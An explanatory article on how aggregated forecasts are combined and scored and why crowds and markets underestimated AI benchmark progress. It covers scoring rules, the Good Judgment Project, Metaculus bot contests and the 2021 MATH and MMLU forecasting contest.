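# When aggregated forecasts fail on questions about unprecedented AI capabilities

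## How forecasts are combined and scored

An aggregated forecast is a single probability, number or date made by combining many people's forecasts. On most subjects it gives better probabilities than asking one expert. In recent years researchers and forecasting websites have collected such forecasts about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and when, a subject with little history to go by. These combined forecasts have often been far off. Mostly the crowd expected AI to take longer than it did to solve a known problem or to do well on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved). On some other matters the crowd expected progress that came late or not at all.

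How bad a forecasting error looks depends partly on the method used to combine the individual forecasts and partly on the rule used to score the result.

### What a forecast contains

The simplest questions have a yes or no answer, and the forecast is a probability, such as a 20% chance that an event happens before a stated date. The answer to other questions is a number (what will the best AI system score on this test by June?) or a date (when will a system first pass it?). A single best guess would leave out most of what the forecaster thinks, so many platforms ask for a distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over the possible values. The forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the distribution's median.

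Some outcomes fall outside the range a question covers. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would first fly resolved only as "later than 29 March 2022" because the question's range ended on that date.

Resolution is the ruling on how a question turned out, based on criteria written in advance. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract. Its guidance rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague and prefers a question about the country's score in a named report for 2050. With such precise criteria, forecasters predict the outcome as the criteria define it, which may differ from what readers care about. If the facts stay unclear, Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, it annuls the question. Forecasters get no score in either case. *Automating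 Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical share of annulled Metaculus questions at about 8%.

### Where the crowd's number comes from

In a survey, the organiser chooses the participants, asks them all the same questions and usually publishes the median answer. A tournament also scores the forecasts and often offers prizes. Researchers studying AI forecasting tend to recruit domain experts and superforecasters. They choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters, a term popularised by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, are generalists with an unusually accurate record on earlier short-term questions. Only short-term questions resolve quickly enough for forecasters to build such a record.

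Metaculus is a reputation platform, where forecasters stake no money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards, tournament prizes and the wish to be right among their motives. Anyone can join, forecast and revise at any time, and the site publishes a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that early answers do not anchor later ones. Until November 2024 the site also maintained a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two were almost equally accurate.

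Prediction markets express forecasts as prices. On Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 63 cents is read as a 63% chance. Polymarket works in much the same way, while Manifold uses play money and lets any user open a market. Buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, but the displayed probability also depends on the site's rules. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers (the bid) and the lowest a seller will accept (the ask). With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, it displays 37%, even if no one has traded at that price. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old in a quiet market.

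Prediction-market prices are decent probability estimates, but they have a known bias. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached. They also found a favourite–longshot bias, in which cheap contracts on unlikely outcomes pay off less often than their prices imply. This pattern suggests that a 3-cent price usually overstates the event's probability.

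### Five forecasters, three answers

Suppose five people forecast whether an AI system will pass some test by the end of the year, and they say 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

The median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the sum of the five answers divided by five, or 97/5 = 19.4%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this plain averaging as the most common way to combine forecasts.

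The third method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Taking the natural logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the five answers into −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and +0.41. They average −2.00. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.135, and 0.135/1.135 is a probability of 11.9%. (Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same result, which is why some authors call this method the geometric mean of odds.)

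The same five people therefore believe 10%, 12% or 19%, depending on who does the arithmetic. The methods also react differently when one person changes their mind:

| The five forecasts | Median | Mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 10% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| The 60% becomes 90% | 10% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| The 2% becomes 0.1% | 10% | 19.0% | 6.9% |

The mean shifts with the boldest forecaster's probability but barely changes when the most sceptical forecaster cuts theirs twentyfold. The median does not move in either case. The log-odds average responds to both changes, but this sensitivity makes it fragile at extreme probabilities. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so a single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) adopts this convention, except that the combined forecast becomes 50% if another forecaster has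 said 100%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right method depends on what the forecasts represent. The plain mean is correct if the forecasters describe alternative cases of which only one applies, for instance if they read the question in different ways and one reading will turn out to be the official one. If instead each forecaster started from the same prior probability and then saw separate, independent evidence, it is correct to multiply the odds. For the five forecasters, with a prior of 50%, this gives 1/49 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 1/4 × 3/2, or about one chance in 22,000, because four independent reasons for doubt far outweigh one reason for belief.

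Hardly anyone would publish that figure, because people who forecast AI have mostly read the same papers and seen the same demonstrations. Some aggregators compromise by "extremising", which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above one. Tammet and colleagues note that this has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. None of these rules can remove a mistake that all five people share.

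When forecasters predict a number, their median is always more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because every forecast on the other side of the median from the true value is further away than the median is. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, found that the mean beat most forecasters in only 67% of cases. Beating most forecasters doesn't require much accuracy, though. In their data, the median and the mean both missed by about 20% on average, compared with 22% for a forecaster picked at random and 15% for the contest winners.

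### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs, and all three rules below are proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show the problem with the obvious rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a person who forecasts 17% averages 0.72 under this rule. A person who forecasts 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

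The oldest is the Brier score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to a paper of 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Analysts average this score over many questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities uniformly at random scores 0.33 on average.

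The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are better in this form too. Metaculus bases its scores on this rule but drops the minus sign, so higher is better. The tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

Take a forecast of 2% for an event that then happens. Its Brier score is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, and its logarithmic score is −ln(0.02) = 3.91. The two scales differ, so the fair comparison is with what other forecasts would have earned:

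| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 0.996 | 6.21 | 0.000004 | 0.002 |

Lowering a forecast from 10% to 2% raises the Brier penalty by 19% and the logarithmic penalty by 70% if the event happens. Lowering it further to 0.2% barely changes the Brier penalty, which is the squared distance between the forecast and 1 and is already close to its maximum. The logarithmic penalty depends on ratios, so it grows by another 2.3 each time the forecaster divides the probability by ten, with no upper limit. Under both rules, the reward for an extreme forecast that turns out right is tiny, as the last two columns show.

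The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared daily forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193 (lower is better), but its logarithmic score was infinite because at least once it gave zero probability to what then happened. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected to a rule that makes this "an unforgivable sin". Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. There is a good case for the logarithmic score when events are rare and have large consequences, since somebody preparing for a disaster would act differently on 2% and on 0.2%, and the Brier score hardly separates them.

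Number and date questions need a rule for whole distributions. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The formula computes the Brier score of the forecast "the result will be at most x" for every threshold x and adds up the scores.

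A crowd forecast that is confident but wrong can score far worse than one that treats every outcome as equally likely. If the best AI system scores 50 on a test marked from 0 to 100, a forecast of exactly 20 gets a CRPS of 30, where lower is better. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 40, with the same median of 20, gets 23.3. Spreading it evenly from 0 to 100 gets 8.3.

A crowd's score also depends on when its forecast is scored. Suppose a question is open for 100 days. The crowd's forecast is 10% for the first 80 days, then news breaks and it stays at 95% until the event happens on the last day. The Brier score is 0.0025 at closing, but 0.65 when averaged over the question's life, which is how Metaculus scores its forecasters. The two scores differ only because of the horizon, the time between a forecast and the date that settles its question.

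### Calibration, and what it can hide

Forecasters are calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus says its Community Prediction is calibrated across the site. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

An invented example shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. Of 200 questions, 60 resolve yes. One forecaster says 30% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. Their Brier score is 0.21. A second says 90% on 50 questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 do. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09. If the second forecaster halves every probability, to 45% and 5%, the questions keep their order, so discrimination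 is unchanged, but the forecasts are no longer calibrated and the score worsens to 0.14. Dimitriadis and colleagues split any average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the events themselves.

The last term explains why a good forecaster can get a mediocre score. If each event has a 50% chance of happening, a forecaster who correctly assigns 50% to each still scores 0.25.

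A crowd can be well calibrated overall and still forecast badly on AI questions. Suppose it assigns 10% to each of 5,000 questions. On 4,900 of them, about topics such as elections, prices and court cases, exactly 10% resolve yes. The remaining 100 ask whether AI will reach some milestone, and 60 of those resolve yes. Overall, 550 of the 5,000 events happened, or 11%, so the crowd looks very well calibrated. On the AI questions alone, its Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. In a milder version of this point, Metaculus warns that its good results across a broad set of questions do not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

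Forecasts on one kind of question can be scored separately, but there are often too few questions to judge their accuracy. Each question has only one outcome, and Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many outcomes to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. A standard statistical calculation gives a minimum of about 180 questions if the outcomes are independent. Outcomes of questions about AI seldom are, because one strong new model can settle a dozen questions in the same week.

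## Where crowds and markets have beaten experts on other subjects

The best evidence for aggregation comes from subjects where hundreds of questions have been settled, such as foreign politics, prices, sport and the weather. The best-known experiment began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research useful to the intelligence services, had teams of researchers compete to find ways of forecasting world events more accurately. *Research summary prediction polling* gives examples of the questions: whether a certain ruler would lose power, how likely an armed conflict was and what a commodity would cost.

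### The Good Judgment Project

Philip Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project recruited thousands of people, who made nearly one million forecasts about international politics, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025).

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the results in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). IARPA asked nearly 500 questions over four years, most with horizons between a month and a year. It also ran a control group, whose combined forecast the teams had to beat. The Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

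The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, which let it measure how much some of its methods improved accuracy. According to the book, a tutorial on probabilistic reasoning that took about an hour to read improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the whole year. Forecasters who worked in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. These figures come from the people who designed the methods, but random assignment makes them more trustworthy than most claims of this kind.

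Selecting forecasters by their track records also helped. After each year, the project designated the most accurate 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters. If they had got there by luck, most would have fallen back the following year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that they typically stayed in the top 2%, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters. One year's scores therefore account for about 42% (0.65 squared) of the variation in the next year's, which makes past accuracy a useful but incomplete guide to future accuracy.

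The project also improved its accuracy by changing how it combined forecasts. Its best formulas gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then extremised the result, meaning they moved it further from 50%. Suppose the weighted average is 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds to 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. The reasoning is that each forecaster stays a little too close to 50% because they know only part of the evidence, while the group knows more than any member. Extremising too much would make the forecast overconfident, but the project could check its formula against hundreds of resolved questions and adjust it.

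Accounts differ on how well calibrated the volunteers were. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy over three years of the tournament. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes the same project's forecasts as tending towards overconfidence. The volunteers still compare well with the national security officials in that second study, which calls the officials' intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

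### Markets against polls

Economists tend to prefer prediction markets to polls, because a trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared the two methods in a forecasting tournament that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a "prediction poll", in which participants stated probabilities, revised them whenever they liked and received Brier scores. The two groups forecast 261 events over two seasons.

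Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. The polls became more accurate than the markets once the researchers used forecasts from people polled in teams, gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions. A plausible reason is that a trader who buys a contract that settles in ten months ties up their stake until then, while a poll participant can give an honest forecast without tying anything up.

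*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review by the project's researchers, states the result more cautiously: the best polls, combined with the best algorithms, were often at least as accurate as markets. A survey organiser who publishes a simple average or median should therefore not cite the project's success as support, because the project's simple mean was less accurate than the market.

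Markets have a smaller lead in predicting whether published findings will hold up. *Predicting replicability* pooled four projects that repeated published studies after forecasters had predicted the results in both surveys and markets. If a price or average belief of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 75 of 103 studies (73%) and the surveys on 68 (66%). A gap of seven studies could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

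The markets were usually right when they predicted that a finding would fail to replicate, but they predicted success too often. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only three replicated. Of the 72 they expected to replicate, the totals imply that only 47, or 65%, did.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called the site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now" on American television. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, then checked the claim against its own forecasts of central bank decisions. Karvetski reports in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* that the superforecasters did better. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells those forecasts, so an outside calculation is more useful. One in Advisor Perspectives (2026), a publication for financial advisers, also found superforecasters more accurate than Polymarket. A blend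 with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters and 40% on the market price gave the best results.

In that comparison, events that either source gave less than a 20% chance almost never happened, and events given more than an 80% chance almost always did. Both sources' forecasts in these ranges should have been closer to 0% or 100%. The market's error is consistent with the favourite–longshot bias.

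### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

The most repeated fact about the tournament is that superforecasters using only public information beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%. David Ignatius made the figure public in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column. He reported that the project's best forecasters had done about that much better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts, but he did not include the scores behind the comparison.

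Goldstein, Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten (2015), the main open study of the question, compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran internally for staff with security clearances. The project's best method was clearly more accurate than the market, but the two differed in both who made the forecasts and how those forecasts were combined. The project's method weighted, combined and extremised the forecasts of its poll forecasters, only some of whom were superforecasters, while the analysts' forecast was the price in a market that apparently had little trading.

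Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research reviewed this evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and called the 30% claim a misconception. They attributed part of the gap to the aggregation method. When they compared one market with another, the Good Judgment Project's market for its volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market.

What remains is still surprising. Volunteers reading newspapers matched people with classified material, at least when both groups traded in markets. But the comparison says little about how an analyst's considered written judgement would have scored, and there are few good ways to find out. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives three reasons: the events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and the most important judgements are often secret. Experts with a reputation to protect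 have little reason to help. Tetlock, in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, points out that the best a high-status forecaster can do in a numerical contest is tie. (A later tournament put superforecasters and experts side by side on questions about AI, with less flattering results for both.)

### A million forecasts

In the largest test so far, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University collected resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus instead of recruiting volunteers, and compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The paper, by Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead, appeared in *PNAS* in 2026; an earlier preprint was titled *The knowability of the future*. The team analysed 1,014,122 forecasts, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). The forecasts span ten years and twelve subject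 areas, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

The main result is that the forecasts were closely calibrated. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). This held broadly across the platforms and many of the subjects.

NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the relevant information was not yet available. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because the forecasts better distinguished events that would happen from those that would not.

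However, the first quarter of a contract's life ends about five days before a week-long contract resolves and three years before a four-year question does. If a sample mixes the two, good calibration after the first quarter may be only weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead, for which resolved questions are scarce.

The overall figure also obscures consistent errors within some subjects. The platforms overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. The preprint's abstract mentioned "systematic biases" in passing and concluded that the future might be knowable earlier and more broadly than people assume. The published abstract is more guarded, saying that the biases appear in "highly consequential areas" and that the platforms offer no certainty about individual events.

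It is unclear whether the result for technology contradicts the record on AI, where crowds have mostly underestimated progress. Technology is one of the twelve subject areas, and neither the abstract nor the press accounts list what it contains or give a separate result for AI. It could include product launches and company announcements as well as questions about what AI systems can do. Launches often miss their deadlines, so a market could easily overestimate the chance that a company will release a product by June and underestimate the chance that a system will score 80% on a test by June. If the first kind of question is much more common, it would determine whether the average shows overestimation or underestimation. The finding therefore cannot be used to correct AI forecasts.

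Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" because a market could meet it by pricing every team at 50%. The objection has some force because sport makes up a large part of trading on prediction markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts 43.2 million trades on Kalshi's sports contracts up to the end of 2025, enough to dominate the exchange. An answer to Decker has to show that market prices are more accurate than a rival forecast.

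Crowds and markets mostly beat experts on other subjects. ForecastBench, a continuing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, takes half of its 500 questions per round from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a fourth site. It shows entrants the current price or crowd forecast, which they could simply copy. *The copier line* concluded that no entry demonstrably does better than copying and that the great majority demonstrably do worse. Only two entries, one of them the superforecasters, came close to being exceptions.

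A market that is hard to beat can still miss available information. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) used 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, where prices should be at their best, to test an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the traders had missed something that a program could find by searching the news.

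### Professional forecasters, bots and the wrong kind of crowd

Metaculus runs a regular contest called FutureEval that compares its best human forecasters with AI forecasting programs, or bots. The spring 2026 round ran from January to mid-April. Ben Wilson of Metaculus writes in *FutureEval Spring Results* that 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. The questions ranged from the number of cars Tesla would deliver in the quarter to the average price of petrol in April.

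Metaculus had ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros and picks for their records on the site, answer 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. To choose a bot team fairly, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros did not answer and took the top ten. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

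The contest measures the gap between the teams with a version of the logarithmic score:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots say 60% and the Pros 80%, and the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.75), or about −29. Zero means a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better. Over six rounds the averages were:

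| Round | Top bots against Pros | Significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' lead over the bots had almost disappeared by 2026. That spring, the Pros still outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. Results on ForecastBench were similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters.

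In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros. Averaging the forecasts of two to ten bots raised the score to around −2, but larger teams tended to do worse, until the decline levelled off at about fifty bots. The summer round showed the same pattern on a larger scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for all 274 together. Converted from logarithms, these scores mean that on a typical question the top ten gave the actual outcome about 0.3% less probability than the Pros did, and all 274 together gave it about 11% less.

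Using the median partly explains this. It keeps a few wild answers from distorting the crowd's forecast, but in a group of 274 it also gives the ten best-informed members little influence, so if most bots are mediocre, the median forecast will be too. Metaculus interprets its spring data in a similar way, with each extra bot helping less, and eventually not at all, as weaker ones join.

The bots were also more alike than their number suggests. Metaculus entered 65 of its own in the spring round, each using a different language model but the same written instructions. In those instructions, Metaculus told the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice on most questions (about two thirds of the spring round's yes-or-no questions resolved no), but if it is wrong for some class of questions, it pushes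 all 65 bots' forecasts in the same direction.

The Metaculus Community Prediction includes everyone who answers, good or bad, and it has still ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. People choose which questions to answer and probably avoid those they know nothing about, while a bot answers whatever questions its maker gives it. Weak forecasters may therefore do less harm to a human crowd than to a crowd of bots. A large crowd can help or hurt accuracy, depending on who is in it and how much their mistakes overlap.

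### The conditions behind the successes

Next-day temperature is unusually well suited to forecasting. Each day, Kalshi lists contracts on the next day's high in several American cities. Each contract covers a range such as "82–83°F", so the prices together form a full probability distribution. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared five years of these prices with the leading American and European weather forecasts.

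In six of seven cities, the market beat the most accurate public forecast, the National Blend of Models, which combines the output of many weather models. After one hour of trading, the market's typical error across all cities was about 10% smaller than the National Blend's. The two forecasts then converged, and from one update to the next the National Blend moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it.

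A trader in a temperature market who gets the forecast wrong loses money the next day and can try again. Past records show how often a city has reached 90°F on a given date. This gives traders a solid reference class, a set of earlier cases whose frequency can serve as the starting probability. Outcomes also accumulate quickly, with seven cities producing about 2,500 a year.

The other successes had the same advantages to a lesser degree. IARPA's questions mostly settled within a year, and FutureEval's within months. Wars, changes of government and commodity prices have long histories from which forecasters can estimate base rates. Central banks meet on a schedule and have made the same kind of decision many times.

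Quick feedback helps organisers combine forecasts, as well as helping forecasters learn. The Good Judgment Project could identify superforecasters, weight people by their records and tune its extremising formula only because it had hundreds of results. Metaculus could pick ten good bots out of 274 for the same reason. When questions take a decade to settle, an organiser can still collect forecasts and take the median, but has no way to know whose forecasts deserve more weight. Whether forecasts are accurate over such long horizons is a separate question, on which there is much less evidence.

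These conditions may not be enough. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that market prices on infectious disease did worse than simple baseline forecasts, even though traders had regular case counts from health agencies. They note that participants are self-selected and typically have no training in epidemiology.

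Rare outbreaks are even harder to forecast, because traders have little history on which to base a price. When news broke in May 2026 of hantavirus on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that the price had fallen to 5% once the shock wore off. Either number could be defended whatever happens, so a single outcome will not show which was better.

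## The 2021 contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

Forecasters do best on subjects with long records and quick results, and a new AI benchmark has little of either. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

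### Four benchmarks and $30,000

Dan Hendrycks, then one of Steinhardt's graduate students, was the lead author of the two benchmarks that attracted the most attention. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics contests, and the system has to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. The best model scored 6.9% when the benchmark came out in early 2021. Ajeya Cotra reports in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. They had an hour for 20 problems and could not use calculators, which made the test look harder than it was. Matthew Barnett later went through the problems and thought that many, perhaps most, needed only routine methods.

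MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. Random guessing scores about 25%. Most accounts give the starting score as 44%, which the language model GPT-3 achieved after seeing a few example questions. But Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, also lists 48.9% for the UnifiedQA system and 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training. The crowd's forecast of 57.1% for June 2022 implied a gain of 13, 8 or 3 points, depending on which score is used as the start.

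The other two benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises actions in short videos, and the robust version of CIFAR-10 measures how well it classifies small pictures altered to fool it.

Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four dates, with more for the later ones. Two other questions, about computing power, brought the total to $30,000. About 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout per person was about $20 for each benchmark and date. The prize pool was fixed, which gave contestants a reason not to share their arguments. Anyone could apparently enter, although Cotra calls the contestants superforecasters.

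Contestants submitted probability distributions, and Hypermind combined these into one crowd distribution for each date.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Benchmark | 30 June | Crowd's forecast in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (started at 6.9%) | 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH | 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH | 2024 | 31% | probably 91.1% |
| MATH | 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU (started at 44%) | 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
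| Something Something v2 | 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The last two MATH results are less certain than the others. Metaculus opened questions with the same criteria in July 2022, but *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* and its MMLU counterpart were still unresolved in autumn 2025. The 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question about the best score by 1 January 2025, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). A record can only rise, so the June 2025 figure must be at least that high. The 91.1% appears without a date beside the MATH question on a Metaculus page and is probably the June 2024 result. Even if it is not, the record had already reached 69.6% by June 2023, more than double the 31% the crowd expected for 2024.

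The crowd's forecasts for June 2022 were too low on three benchmarks and too high on one. The two vision results fell near the edges of its distributions but inside its 90% intervals, while the MMLU and MATH results fell outside those intervals. According to Cotra, the crowd had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

For a calibrated forecaster, one result in ten falls outside a 90% interval, so the chance of at least two misses in four is about 5% if the results are independent. These results were not independent, because better language models raise both MATH and MMLU scores, so two misses alone would be weak evidence of poor calibration. The size of the MATH miss is much harder to attribute to chance.

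The crowd's miss was partly a matter of timing. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, within a day of the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, though Google's paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had waited until July, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, but its forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low.

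### A wrong median and a distribution that is too narrow

A forecast can have the wrong median and still be reasonable if its distribution is wide enough to make the actual outcome plausible. For example, two hypothetical MMLU forecasts could both be bell curves centred on 57.1%. If the standard deviation, which measures the width of the curve, is 4 points, the chance of a score of 67.5% or more is about 0.5%. If it is 10 points, the chance is 15%. Someone relying on the second forecast would have known that a score this high was plausible, even though its median was just as wrong.

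Widening the bell curve would not have worked for MATH. For a 90% interval centred on 12.7% to include 50.3%, the standard deviation would have to be about 23 points, which would put more than a quarter of the curve below zero.

The forecast for MATH should have had a long tail of high scores. Suppose a forecaster sees an 85% chance that nobody makes a serious attempt and the score is close to 13%, and a 15% chance that somebody does, with all scores between 15% and 85% equally likely. The median is still about 13%, but the chance of a score at or above the actual result of 50.3% is 7%, which puts that result just inside a 90% interval.

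Hypermind's software did not let people enter a mixture like this, and on some questions it also capped the width of forecasts. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the cap at the time. Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that a freer format would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's 90% interval. The software probably does not explain the miss on MATH, because Lifland had not used all the width available and was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would also have been above the 95th percentile of a freer forecast.

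Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Its members used different software, with no limits on the distribution. They gave about a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

### The second round

After the first results, Hypermind's contestants could revise their forecasts for 2023 until 14 August 2022. Steinhardt, who had been more pessimistic than the crowd in 2021, published his own forecasts in July. The medians that month were:

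| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th percentile of his distribution for MMLU. He ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the superforecasters and experts who predicted the same benchmarks in a separate tournament, and then Hypermind.

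Hypermind's crowd had improved on MATH. Its median was slightly further from the result of 69.6% than the other two medians, but its distribution was narrower and still included the result, so Steinhardt judged its forecast the best of the three on that benchmark. On MMLU, the result again fell far outside the crowd's distribution.

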